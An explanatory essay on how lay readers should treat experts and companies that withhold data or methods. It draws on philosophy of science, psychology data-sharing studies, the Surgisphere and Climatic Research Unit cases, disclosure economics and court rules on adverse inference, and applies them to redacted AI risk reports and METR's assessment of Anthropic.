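# Withheld data and methods as a warning sign when AI evidence is proprietary

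## Why does refusing to share data count against an expert?

Withholding means not publishing the data, methods, model or results on which a public claim rests. Scientists have long treated it as a fault, and people who cannot judge a scientific claim for themselves are often told to distrust an expert who does it. That advice developed around academic research, where publishing is normal. But the companies that build artificial intelligence hold much of the best evidence about what it can do and how dangerous it is, and they publish only part of that evidence. Whether withholding is also a warning sign in their case depends on why it was one in academic research.

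### Judging people instead of evidence

The advice is for lay readers, who cannot assess the technical evidence themselves and must decide whom to believe. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011) takes up their problem in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* out of a concern for democracy. Good policy on a technical matter has to follow the science, but it also needs the consent of citizens who cannot check the science. She argues that citizens can instead judge the people who report the research, and whether the trustworthy ones agree. This requires only a high school education and the ability to search the Web, with the relevant facts appearing in the first few results or one link away.

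The reader has to assess a person's expertise, honesty, and epistemic responsibility. Anderson defines expertise as being in a position to know, with access to the evidence and the skills to evaluate it. Honesty requires more than not lying, since a person can mislead by reporting only some of what they believe. Her signs of doubtful honesty include cherry-picked statistics, a record of faking data, and funding from someone with a stake in the conclusion. She uses "epistemic responsibility" to mean responding to the evidence and arguments that others raise.

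Accountability to other experts matters because even a skilled and honest expert can be careless or become too attached to a theory. A lay reader can't tell from looking at an experiment that it went wrong, but other experts can. So Anderson looks for an outward sign that an expert has answered to them, and calls it "responsive accountability to the community of inquirers". When scientists answer to their colleagues, lay readers benefit from scrutiny they couldn't carry out themselves.

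She distinguishes dogmatism from arrogance. A dogmatist keeps repeating a claim while ignoring the counterevidence, which leaves no reason to think he reached it by weighing evidence. An arrogant expert wants others to accept a claim on his say-so and refuses to justify it, and so takes an authority that nobody gave him. An expert who demands belief but won't show his data is arrogant in this sense.

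Anderson lists several marks of irresponsibility, among them promoting crackpot theories in other fields. The first on her list is "evasion of peer-review", and it has four parts:

1. refusing to share data "for no good reason";
2. refusing to reveal methods and procedures in enough detail for others to replicate the experiments;
3. failing to submit the research to peer-reviewed journals;
4. publicizing the ideas in the press or in political circles before making the case to experts.

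She explains another sign, repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation, with a page of text and an invented dialogue about whale fossils. She writes only that evasion is "plain enough".

Anderson's own test case is climate change. Scientists who rejected human-caused warming were eager to talk to the press, but their dissent did not appear in the peer-reviewed literature. Anderson considers an innocent explanation, that journals were turning away sound papers. She rejects it because the dissenters would then have had unfairly rejected manuscripts and referees' comments to show, and they had produced none. This is a good argument because, if the innocent explanation were true, there would be evidence that outsiders could look for. Ordinary academic refusals to share data are often harder to interpret.

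### What sharing does

Scientists were expected to share their work long before Anderson's list. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1942) described four norms that he thought scientists held each other to. He called one of them "communism", meaning common ownership. Findings come out of collaboration and belong to the community, so keeping them secret violates the norm. The discoverer keeps recognition and esteem, perhaps a law named after him, but has no right to control how others use the result.

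Merton's example of a violator is Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English natural philosopher who left important discoveries unpublished. Colleagues admired his talent and possibly his modesty, and nobody suspected him of hiding a weak result, but they still disapproved. Aldous Huxley called such a man "selfish and anti-social". Merton observed that scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when it serves no ulterior motive. So the original complaint against secrecy was that it deprives others of something they are owed. A further complaint is that the secretive scientist might also be wrong.

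Sharing can also make research more reliable. When scientists publish their methods, other laboratories can repeat the work and check the result. Open data and open argument let critics find mistakes. Anderson gives the example of the "hockey stick", a reconstruction of Northern Hemisphere temperatures over the past thousand years, published in the late 1990s. Two critics attacked it in print, and the US National Academy of Sciences investigated and found errors but confirmed the substance. One of the original researchers went on to publish corrected work with better data. Readers have better reason to believe the corrected version than the original, partly because of the hostile critics.

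Sharing also deters fraud. Merton thought fraud was almost absent from science. He doubted that scientists were better people than anyone else, and credited checking by other scientists instead, since a researcher has little to gain by inventing a result that rivals can test. His view of how rare fraud is seems optimistic, because undetected fraud would leave the same clean record, but checking would still deter fraud even if he was wrong about that. Merton also drew a corollary that bears directly on the fourth item of Anderson's list. When a scientist's main audience is the public rather than other scientists, he has an incentive to evade the norms, because laypeople often cannot tell a spurious claim to scientific authority from a genuine one.

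Remco Heesen's *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* argues from a game-theoretic model that scientists who simply want to maximize their credit will in many cases share their results, even without a social contract or enforcement. If this is right, an academic who refuses to share is usually giving up credit, and it is reasonable to wonder what they are getting in return. A refusal is much less notable when sharing would not have benefited the expert.

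### Two things a refusal does

People who say that a refusal "counts against" an expert tend to run two effects together.

An expert's refusal to share data may be evidence that the data are bad and the expert knows it, or that the expert doesn't care what critics would find. How much the reader learns depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a refusal is if the claim is unsound than if it is sound. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being sound, and experts with unsound claims refuse three times as often as experts with sound ones. A refusal should then lower the reader's estimate to 25%. But if everyone in the field refuses, whatever the state of their evidence, the ratio is one and the estimate should stay at 50%. For the same reason, a source that withholds one result of a kind it normally publishes is more suspicious than a source that never publishes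 such results.

Whatever the motive, a refusal also leaves the claim without support that it could have had. Suppose the same reader starts out 50% confident in the claim, and an independent check would pass 90% of sound claims and 10% of unsound ones. If the expert had shared the data and the claim had passed, the reader would now be 90% confident. Without the check, the reader stays at 50%. The reader has no new reason to think the claim false, but has less reason to think it true than the expert's confident tone might suggest.

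Merton's point about deterrence complicates the reader's starting estimate. The reader presumably started at 50% rather than 20% partly because scientists who make such claims know that somebody will test them. An expert who knows that nobody can test a claim is under less pressure to get it right, so that expert's word alone deserves somewhat less trust from the start. This lower trust reflects the lack of checking and doesn't imply that the expert is dishonest.

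A good reason for withholding data addresses the suspicion about the source, but it doesn't support the claim, which can only be supported by checking it some other way.

### Data, methods and good reasons

Anderson excuses experts who have a good reason for not sharing data, but her wording makes no such exception for methods. She does not explain the difference, and it may be an accident of drafting, but there are reasons to support it. If a laboratory publishes its methods but not its data, others can still test the claim by gathering new data. Without the methods, nobody can repeat the experiment, and it may be unclear what the published numbers measure. Sharing data also often affects the privacy of third parties, such as patients, which sharing methods seldom does.

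An episode from influenza research shows the limits of this defence. In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert committee that advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished manuscripts about experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu more transmissible in ferrets. The board recommended publishing the conclusions but leaving out the methods. NIH (2012), the US agency that had funded the research, explained that the details could have let people who wished to do harm replicate the experiments. NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* calls the recommendation unprecedented, and the board went on to review revised manuscripts in March 2012. The reason for secrecy was serious, and it applied to the methods because a checker and an attacker would need the same details to replicate the experiments.

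It would be odd to call a virologist epistemically irresponsible for following that advice. The advice came from an outside committee that had read the full manuscripts, so a lay reader did not have to take the researchers' word that secrecy was necessary.

A good reason can excuse a source for withholding either data or methods, so the distinction between the two doesn't help in judging the source's character. It is more useful in judging how well a claim is supported, because a claim usually loses more support when its methods are secret than when its data are. It is therefore sensible to extend Anderson's exception to methods, though the exception excuses only the person and does not restore the claim's lost support. It is harder to decide which reasons are good, particularly when a company offers them.

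### Why AI strains the rule

Merton saw that common ownership of findings was incompatible with treating technology as private property. He quoted an 1897 American court decision that an inventor's discovery is "his absolute property" and that he may withhold it from the public. In *To be Scientific is to be Communist*, Liam Kofi Bright and Heesen go further and argue that commercial research differs in kind from academic research and is often epistemically inferior. They tentatively propose that the norm of sharing is what makes research scientific at all. On that view, a company that keeps its findings to itself is doing something other than science, rather than behaving badly as a scientist, and the lay reader loses the protections that came with science.

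AI companies withhold information in several ways. Some keep a model's weights closed, meaning they don't release its learned parameters, so outsiders can at most send it queries. Developers also often write a private and a public version of a risk report, which argues how dangerous their models are, and may redact passages or figures before publication. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a redacted risk report in August 2026 and showed a private version to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

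A few months later, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data so that METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The answer matters to the public because it bears on how quickly AI systems might come to improve themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions but notes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full text, Anthropic declined. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), that the omitted material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's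 work".

Anderson's three assessments disagree about Anthropic. In her climate case, all three counted against the dissenters: they tended to have less expertise, some had oil money behind them, and they avoided their peers. Anthropic's researchers have the expertise, and they have better access than any professor to evidence about what happens inside Anthropic. The company also has an obvious commercial stake in what people believe about its models. And it has refused to share data, for a reason that is lawful and may or may not be good. A reader who applies the criteria one at a time will trust the company on the first, distrust it on the second, and be unsure about the third.

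Anderson's fallback advice, that laypeople suspend judgment until experts reach a consensus, doesn't help much either. A consensus needs many diverse inquirers, and only Anthropic and METR have examined this evidence in full. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Laypeople could end up suspending judgment indefinitely, while legislators still have to decide what to do.

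The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). He accepted that there was a case against publication, but wrote that the reason given reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. This would let a few members of Parliament see the evidence, but they are mostly lay readers and would still need experts who were free to examine it.

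## How strong a warning is a refusal in academic science?

If refusing to share data is a mark of irresponsibility, as Anderson holds, researchers who refuse should on the whole write worse papers than those who share. Psychologists have looked for this pattern several times, with mixed results. What we can infer from a refusal depends just as much on how often researchers refuse, which other studies have measured.

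### Do authors who refuse have weaker papers?

*Willingness to Share Research Data* (Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar, 2011) was the first systematic test of whether a refusal is a warning sign. It drew on a 2005 study in which Wicherts and other colleagues requested the data from 141 recent papers in four American Psychological Association journals, to see how much outliers affected the results. All the authors had signed a statement agreeing to share data for such checks, but 73% did not share.

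The 2011 study used 49 of those papers, from two of the journals. Their authors had sent at least some data for 21. For 13 of the other 28, they never answered the request or its two reminders. For 12, they promised to send the data later and still hadn't six years on. They declined for only three, because they had lost the data or had no time to prepare it.

The researchers couldn't check data they didn't have, so they looked for mistakes in the published results. A psychology paper usually reports a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size and the design) and a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. The p-value can be calculated from the other two numbers, so anyone can check whether the reported one is correct. Psychologists conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below .05, and the 49 papers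 contained 1,148 significant results.

| | Data shared (21 papers) | Data not shared (28 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Results reported as significant | 561 | 587 |
| Misreported p-values | 13 | 36 |
| Of these, wrong at the second decimal | 4 | 28 |
| Papers calling a non-significant result significant | 0 | 7 |
| Average p-value per paper | .0079 | .0124 |
| Share of p-values between .03 and .05 | 9.1% | 16.7% |

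Papers whose authors shared their data had about 56% fewer errors, after allowing for the number of results in each paper and their average p-value. Of the 49 errors, 47 made the result look stronger than it was. The evidence was also weaker in papers whose authors had not shared. Their p-values were higher on average by 0.72 standard deviations, which is fairly large by the standards of psychology, and a p-value close to .05 is weaker evidence because it is easier to bring below that threshold by analysing the data differently. None of the seven papers with the most serious kind of error came from authors who had shared their data. Chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about 1.5% of the time.

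Wicherts and colleagues noted that either fear of exposure or untidiness could produce this pattern. A researcher who keeps messy files will make more mistakes when copying numbers and have more trouble finding the data when asked. The paper cites a survey of 192 Dutch psychologists in which only a third reported archiving their data. For a lay reader, the cause may not matter much. If messy researchers refuse more often and make more errors, a refusal is still a warning about the paper, even though readers can't judge the author's honesty from it.

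The choice of papers is a bigger problem. The researchers picked these two journals partly because nobody there had declined on grounds of ethics, ownership or unfinished work. This made the comparison cleaner but excluded the refusals with the most respectable reasons, so a link between refusing and making errors should be easier to find in this sample than among refusals in general.

### Later tests

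Nuijten, Borghuis and colleagues (2017), in *Journal Data Sharing Policies and Statistical Reporting Inconsistencies in Psychology*, expected to confirm the link. Wicherts was one of the team. They used a program called statcheck, which finds test results in the text of a paper and recomputes the p-values automatically, so they could cover thousands of papers. They compared papers with and without public data in three settings, and each time the average rate of inconsistent p-values was slightly higher in the papers *with* public data:

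- 10.7% against 8.8% in two journals on decision making;
- 13.7% against 12.9% in psychology papers from the publisher PLOS and the journal *Frontiers in Psychology*;
- 12.0% against 9.6% in *Psychological Science*, which awards a badge for open data.

These differences are too small and unstable to suggest that sharing makes papers worse. A few results favored sharing. Errors rose less steeply at PLOS than at *Frontiers* after PLOS began to require open data, and in one model the badged papers had fewer errors in 2014, though not in 2015 or 2016. Serious errors were so rare that the statistical tests had little chance of detecting a difference in their frequency.

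Nuijten and colleagues' result may not refute that of Wicherts and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Wicherts and colleagues studied authors who were asked for their data and did not share them. Nuijten and colleagues looked at whether authors had posted their data, and an author who hasn't posted data may still be willing to send them to a colleague who asks.

Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2023), in *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*, repeated the original study much more closely. They first obtained the 2011 data from Wicherts, who also sent his analysis code without being asked, and reproduced his results. They then used a new sample of 394 papers from 2012. Vanpaemel and others had already requested the data for these papers and received it for 38% of them. Statcheck could read suitable results in 286 of the 394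 papers, and the team checked every flagged error by hand.

The link between withholding data and making errors largely disappeared. Authors who shared their data had 17% fewer errors instead of 56% fewer, with an uncertainty range from roughly 47% fewer to 31% more. Authors withheld data for 67% of the 21 papers that wrongly called a result significant, and for 62% of the other 265. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 1.1, compared with 2 in the original sample. The team also tried 96 reasonable ways of analysing the number of errors, and only seven gave a significant link.

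Claesen and colleagues then asked what Wicherts and colleagues would have found if they had used statcheck in 2011. On the original papers, the program's output showed no significant link between sharing and the number of errors, and the estimate changed sign. Part of the reason is that statcheck missed about a third of the results that the original team had found by hand and flagged some correct results as errors. So the 2011 finding may well be right about its own 49 papers. But Claesen and colleagues traced the difference to results in a handful of papers, which is a poor basis for a rule about scientists in general.

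These studies give little support to the idea that authors who refuse to share data make many more reporting errors. Unshared data may still go with weaker evidence, a finding that neither follow-up retested. It may also go with problems that the studies missed, since all three counted errors that a reader can find without the data. A paper can report consistent p-values even if its patients were fabricated or its analysis was badly chosen. Finding such problems usually takes the data, so nobody has a good estimate of how common they are when data are withheld.

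Reporting errors are also common enough that a lay reader should expect some anyway. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) checked over 250,000 p-values from eight major journals. Half of the papers that used significance tests had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had an error that may have changed a conclusion.

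### Most authors don't share

Many journals now require a statement about whether the data are available, and a common choice is to promise them "on reasonable request". *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak) tested this promise on articles that 333 open-access journals published in January 2019. The team asked for the data behind 1,792 papers whose statements indicated a willingness to share. Only 254 authors (14%) replied, and 122 (6.8%) supplied the data. The promise seems to have made no difference, since the team concluded that authors who make no such statement comply with requests at the same rate.

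Medicine as a whole looks similar. The *BMJ* meta-analysis *Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing* (Hamilton, Hong and colleagues, 2023) combined 105 earlier studies covering some 2.1 million articles. An estimated 8% of medical articles published between 2016 and 2021 declared their data public, but only an estimated 2% actually had public data. In 12 studies where researchers had asked authors privately, between 0% and 37% of requests succeeded. The team rated only eight of the 105 studies as having a low risk of bias, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but no plausible correction would make sharing the norm.

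More recent work has not found an improvement. For *Data is not available upon request* (2025), Hussey asked for the data behind 52 articles from 2018 to 2022 that used one test of implicit attitudes. The share of articles with a data availability statement rose from 0% in 2018 to 100% in 2022. Yet authors shared the data for only 27% of the articles, and for just three of the 18 whose authors had promised data on request. Hussey had published criticism of research using this test, which may have discouraged some authors from sharing. But the overall rate is close to the 24% that the psychologist Leroy Wolins reported in 1962.

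Refusals this common can't distinguish sound papers from unsound ones very well. Suppose a quarter of the 1,792 papers in the study by Gabelica and colleagues were unsound, and their authors all withheld the data. For the overall rate to be 93%, about 91% of authors with sound papers must have withheld theirs too. A reader who learns that a paper's data were withheld should then raise the estimated chance that it is unsound from 25% to about 27%. The increase would be even smaller if some authors with unsound papers had shared their data.

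A refusal to share is a stronger warning where sharing is normal. Hamilton and colleagues estimated that 57% of authors working with genetic sequence data made their data public, compared with 1% of authors working with clinical trial data. Journals can also change what is normal. *Judgment and Decision Making* began encouraging authors to submit their data in 2011, and Nuijten and colleagues found that by 2013 and 2014 every article they checked there came with data. An article without data would have been unusual in that journal but ordinary in most medical journals.

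### The reasons authors give

Most authors who withhold data give no reason, because they don't reply. In Gabelica and colleagues' study, 1,538 of the 1,792 authors never responded, and another 132 replied without supplying the data. The Publication Plan's *The reality of data sharing behaviour* (2022), a summary of that study, reports that some authors lacked consent or ethics approval to share, and others had moved on from the project or misplaced the data. In many cases there was no specific barrier.

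Even people who study data sharing often don't share their own data. For their meta-analysis, Hamilton and colleagues needed data from 40 studies of data sharing that had not fully published them. They obtained half. For the other 20, eight requests went unanswered, five teams could not find their data, four raised confidentiality concerns, and three missed the deadline. It would be strange to conclude that all of these researchers had something to hide.

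Hussey describes some of the obstacles. Several authors had left academia or were on leave, and some email addresses no longer worked. Sixteen people told him to contact a co-author, but almost none could supply a working address. One researcher had recently wiped the laptop that held the data for several studies. Another, whom a paper listed as the contact for its data, said they had never had the data. A lay reader who hears only that the authors "would not share" can't tell any of this apart from concealment.

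Four authors told Hussey that ethics prevented them from sharing their data, although their papers had promised it on request. He offered to keep the data private and sign any agreement they wanted. Three of the four then either said the data were lost or stopped replying. These refusals are more troubling than ordinary silence, because an author worried about privacy should welcome an arrangement that protects it. Continuing to refuse suggests that the stated reason was not the real one. It still doesn't show that the results are wrong, since an author may also refuse out of embarrassment at having lost the data.

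A specific promise to share data should be worth more than a stock phrase, but it can also be broken. In *Promised Data Unavailable?*, a February 2026 blog post, Nuijten describes asking for the data from a 2023 trial in which one form of mindfulness therapy appeared to do better than cognitive behavioural therapy. The authors had promised to put the data in a named university repository, with access for any purpose after 12 months. Nine months of emails brought no reply. The journal, *JAMA Psychiatry*, said that it encourages sharing but doesn't require it, and that it could not compel the authors. Because the request was an attempt to verify a surprising result, this silence is more worrying than most, but Nuijten concedes that it is statistically not very exceptional.

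### Surgisphere

The best-known recent case of a refusal preceding a paper's collapse began on 22 May 2020, when *The Lancet* published an analysis of about 96,000 Covid-19 patients in 671 hospitals. It linked higher death rates to hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two malaria drugs that many doctors were then trying against the disease. Within days the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine arm of its trial. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose chief executive, Sapan Desai, was one of the paper's four authors.

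More than a hundred researchers soon signed an open letter about the paper, complaining that the authors had released neither data nor code and had refused to name the hospitals. They pointed out that the paper reported more hospital deaths in Australia than the country had recorded by then. Surgisphere said the error came from filing an Asian hospital under the wrong continent. But hospitals in Melbourne and Sydney told *The Guardian* that they had never heard of the company.

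Desai's three co-authors then arranged an independent review. Surgisphere refused to give the reviewers the full dataset or its contracts with the hospitals, saying this would breach client agreements and confidentiality. On 4 June the three retracted the paper, writing that they could no longer vouch for the data. The same day, *The New England Journal of Medicine* published the retraction of another paper based on the same database.

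Confidentiality is an ordinary reason for not publishing patient records, so in May 2020 a reader who knew only that a medical paper came without its data would have had almost no reason for suspicion. The later refusal was much stronger evidence, because the company would not show the material even to reviewers its own co-authors had chosen, when its reputation depended on the reviewers' verdict. Outsiders could also check the excuse, much as Anderson looked for the climate dissenters' rejected manuscripts. If hundreds of hospitals had supplied records, reporters should have had little trouble finding some that would say so.

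The Surgisphere case is famous because the paper was retracted. Refusals that lead to nothing rarely make the news, so a reader who judges by memorable cases will overestimate how often a refusal comes before a scandal.

### The Climatic Research Unit

The Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia helps produce one of the main records of temperatures over land. For years its researchers resisted requests for the underlying weather station data. Many of the requests came from critics, and some were made under Britain's Freedom of Information Act. The researchers argued that agreements with national weather services prevented them from sharing some of the data. But in 2005 the unit's Phil Jones also told one critic that he saw no reason to hand over data to someone who wanted to find fault with it.

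In November 2009 somebody published more than a thousand of the unit's emails, including one in which Jones asked a colleague to delete correspondence. Many people took them as proof that the unit had been hiding bad science. From the outside, its conduct looked considerably worse than Surgisphere's did a decade later, because Surgisphere gave a polite reason for refusing and kept to it.

Several inquiries followed. In March 2010 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee criticised the unit's habit of withholding information and blamed the university for supporting it, but found no reason to doubt Jones's scientific reputation. That July a review led by Sir Muir Russell, a former civil servant, found "a consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness". It also found that a graph the unit made for the cover of a 1999 report was misleading, but concluded that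 the scientists' rigour and honesty were not in doubt. The deputy information commissioner said the university had not handled requests as the law required, though it was too late to prosecute.

Critics objected that the university had commissioned the Muir Russell review itself, which is a fair reason not to rely too much on its judgment of anyone's honesty. Its most useful work was a practical test in which the reviewers downloaded station data from public archives, wrote their own program in less than two days, and got a temperature record similar to the unit's. In 2011 a group led by Richard Muller, a physicist who had publicly doubted the existing records, analysed a much larger set of stations and also found close agreement.

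The researchers had treated their critics badly, but their main result was sound. A lay reader could have learned that it was sound without knowing Jones's motives, because most of the station data existed elsewhere and other groups, including NASA, had long published similar records. In May 2020, by contrast, nobody outside Surgisphere had a copy of its database.

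## What can a reader infer from silence when disclosure is costly?

When a source refuses to disclose its data or methods, readers usually don't yet know whether its claim is sound, as with Surgisphere in May 2020. They have to estimate the likelihood ratio from what they know about the source and its reasons for staying silent.

### Putting a number on a refusal

A reader can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, to judge how much a refusal to share evidence should count against a claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives a claim a 70% chance of being sound, and that sources refuse to share their evidence for 40% of sound claims and 80% of unsound ones. Out of 100 such claims, 70 are sound and 28 of those are met with a refusal, while 30 are unsound and 24 of those are. Sound claims therefore account for 28 of the 52 refusals,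 so a refusal should lower the reader's estimate from 70% to about 54%.

The same sum is quicker in odds. A 70% chance is odds of 7 to 3 in favour of the claim. The likelihood ratio is 80/40, or 2, so the odds after a refusal are 7 to 6. Other invented rates give very different answers from the same starting point:

| How often sound sources refuse | How often unsound sources refuse | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after a refusal |
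|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 2 | 54% |
| 90% | 95% | 1.06 | 69% |
| 20% | 80% | 4 | 37% |

The wording of the refusal could be identical in all three rows. In the second row, almost everybody refuses, so the reader learns almost nothing from a refusal. The third row shows selective withholding, where the source normally publishes results of this kind but hasn't this time.

Claesen and colleagues found a ratio of about 1.1 for one kind of serious error in psychology papers, which would lower a reader's confidence from 70% to 68%.

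At the rates in the first row, a second refusal for an unrelated reason would lower the estimate from 54% to 37%. But if a company turns down five requests under one blanket policy, the reader should count them as one refusal, because they reflect a single decision.

These rates depend on readers as well as on the field, because sources decide whether to publish partly by guessing what readers will think if they don't.

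### Why silence would be damning if disclosure were free

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, independently analyzed the extreme case in which sellers know how good their product is and can prove it at no cost. Both concluded that buyers should assume the worst about anything a seller withholds.

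Suppose every source holds evidence whose quality is a number from 0 to 1, with all values equally common. Each source wants readers to rate its evidence as highly as possible, and can either publish it or stay silent, but can't fake it. If readers first treated a silent source as average, they would rate it 0.5, and every source above 0.5 would do better by publishing. The sources still silent would then average 0.25, and once readers realised this, every source above 0.25 would publish too. The average would drop to 0.125, and this process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only a source with evidence of quality 0 had nothing to gain by publishing.

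This result doesn't depend on any law or professional norm, but it holds only if everyone knows that the source has the evidence, publishing costs nothing, and readers can verify what the source discloses and draw the right conclusion from what it withholds. Surgisphere's refusal to show its database to its co-authors' reviewers came fairly close to these conditions, since the company claimed to have the data and the reviewers would have seen it privately. Most refusals are much further from them.

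### When publishing has a price

Publishing even favourable evidence can take a source months of staff time or give a competitor something to copy. The accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia added a fixed disclosure cost to the model in 1983, and this model is easy to solve if we assume quality is evenly spread.

Publishing has a cost, c, measured on the same scale as quality. A source with evidence of quality x ends up with x − c if it publishes, because readers see the true quality but the source bears the cost. If it stays silent, it gets the average quality of all silent sources, since readers can't tell them apart. The best sources gain most from publishing, so sources publish only above some cut-off quality, t. Silent sources then range evenly from 0 to t and average t/2. A source at the cut-off does equally well either way, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. As long as c is below 0.5,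 sources below 2c stay silent and their average quality is c.

| Cost of publishing | Share of sources that stay silent | Average quality of silent sources | Average quality of sources that publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 | (nobody publishes) |

On a scale from 0 to 1, a reader who knew nothing about a source would rate its evidence 0.5. If publishing costs the source 0.1 on that scale, silence should lower the rating to 0.1, close to the 0 that full unravelling would give. If publishing costs 0.4, silence should lower the rating only to 0.4. At 0.5, even the best source gains nothing by publishing, so every source stays silent and the reader's rating stays at 0.5.

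Disclosure costs can still leave a source with good evidence underrated. When publishing costs 0.4, a source with evidence of quality 0.75 stays silent and is rated 0.4, because publishing would raise its rating by only 0.35. Readers also seldom observe the cost directly, and a source with weak evidence has an incentive to exaggerate it. A claim that disclosure would be ruinous therefore deserves weight only to the extent that outsiders can check it.

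*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson 2001) reports Verrecchia's later result that sources publish more readily when their information is precise, because withholding precise information hurts them more. The same happens in the simple model, where a disclosure cost of 0.1 keeps 40% of sources silent instead of 20% if the evidence is so noisy that it moves readers only halfway from 0.5 to the quality it shows. So if two pieces of evidence would cost the same to release, silence about a clear measurement is more suspicious than silence about ambiguous observations.

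The cost of disclosure can also fall over time. Christina Zhu points out in lecture slides on Verrecchia's paper that the cut-off for disclosure falls with it, which may help explain why firms report some figures late. If competitors could have used a piece of information last year but have since caught up, a source that still withholds it no longer has its best reason for doing so.

In Verrecchia's model, publishing costs every source the same. In practice it may cost most when the evidence is best, because a competitor would copy a strong method and ignore a weak one. Suppose that publishing is free for sources below 0.8 and ruinous for sources above it. The silent sources are then the top fifth and everyone below about 0.43. Their average is also about 0.43, but nearly a third of them are in the top fifth. A reader who treats silence as mildly bad news will therefore misjudge most of the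 silent sources, even though that reading is correct on average.

### When the source may have nothing to publish

In 1985 another accounting theorist, Ronald Dye, dropped a different assumption, that everyone knows the source has the evidence. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company is silent about a danger because it tested for it and disliked the result or because it never ran the test.

Suppose that publishing is free again, but only three-quarters of sources have any evidence. A source with evidence will publish it if it shows higher quality than readers assume of a silent source, which in this case is one third. A quarter of all sources are silent because they have no evidence, and their true quality averages 0.5. Another quarter are hiding evidence that falls below one third, and their quality averages one sixth. Silent sources as a whole therefore average one third, which matches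 readers' estimate. In general, the estimate is s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of the share of sources without evidence. If only 1% of sources lacked evidence, readers should rate a silent source at about 0.09.

A source with bad results therefore benefits from looking like a source with no results. Readers can reduce this benefit by finding out whether results exist. If a published test plan or a former employee's account suggests that they do, continued silence is much stronger evidence that the results are bad. But a source that expects bad results can also protect itself by never running the test.

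### Are readers suspicious enough?

All these models assume that readers reason correctly about silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested that assumption in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple laboratory game. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or leave the message blank. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. Revealing the number was free and everyone knew that the sender had it, so senders should have revealed every number above 1, and receivers should have taken a blank message to mean 1.

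Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of a blank message. How much senders withheld depended closely on what they expected receivers to guess. Those expectations were accurate on average, so withholding a low number was a sensible response to a trusting audience.

Receivers were too trusting of silence when they did not get repeated feedback, and lay readers seldom get any. Someone who gives a company the benefit of the doubt about an unpublished test will probably never learn the result. Players in a laboratory game may behave differently from citizens reading about a technology they may fear, and people who already distrust a company may well be too suspicious of its silence. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that companies have to publish because the public will punish them if they don't. A column on the economics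 site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers interpret silence.

What a careful reader should infer from silence also depends on how much other readers trust silent sources. Suppose that publishing is free and most readers rate any silent source at 0.4. Sources below 0.4 will then stay silent, and their average is 0.2, so the trusting readers' rating is twice as high as it should be. A reader who has learned about unravelling and assumes the worst is also wrong, because some silent sources are only slightly below 0.4 and stay silent because disclosure would lower their rating.

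### What courts do with missing evidence

Judges have dealt with this problem for centuries. In an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not give them back. The chief justice told the jury to value the stones as the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced the jewel. *Nonproduction of Witnesses as Deliberative Evidence*, an American law journal article, cites the case as an early example of courts pressing litigants to produce their best evidence. It also quotes the eighteenth-century judge Lord Mansfield's maxim that courts should weigh evidence by what one side could have produced and the other could have contradicted.

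The modern version is called an adverse inference. Michigan Courts' *Missing Physical Evidence* sets out the rule from a 2005 state case, *Ward v Consol Rail*. A jury may hold missing evidence against a party only if:

1. the party controlled the evidence and could have produced it;
2. the party has no reasonable excuse for failing to do so;
3. the evidence is material, does not merely repeat other evidence, and is not equally available to the other side.

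Judges and economists have arrived at much the same exceptions. The first condition covers Dye's problem, since a party that never had the evidence can't be hiding it. The second allows for Verrecchia's costs. The third excuses refusals like the Climatic Research Unit's, where critics could get most of the data elsewhere. In *Ward*, the defendant showed that it had disposed of the evidence as part of its business routine. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the trial judge should have told jurors to draw no inference if they accepted that excuse.

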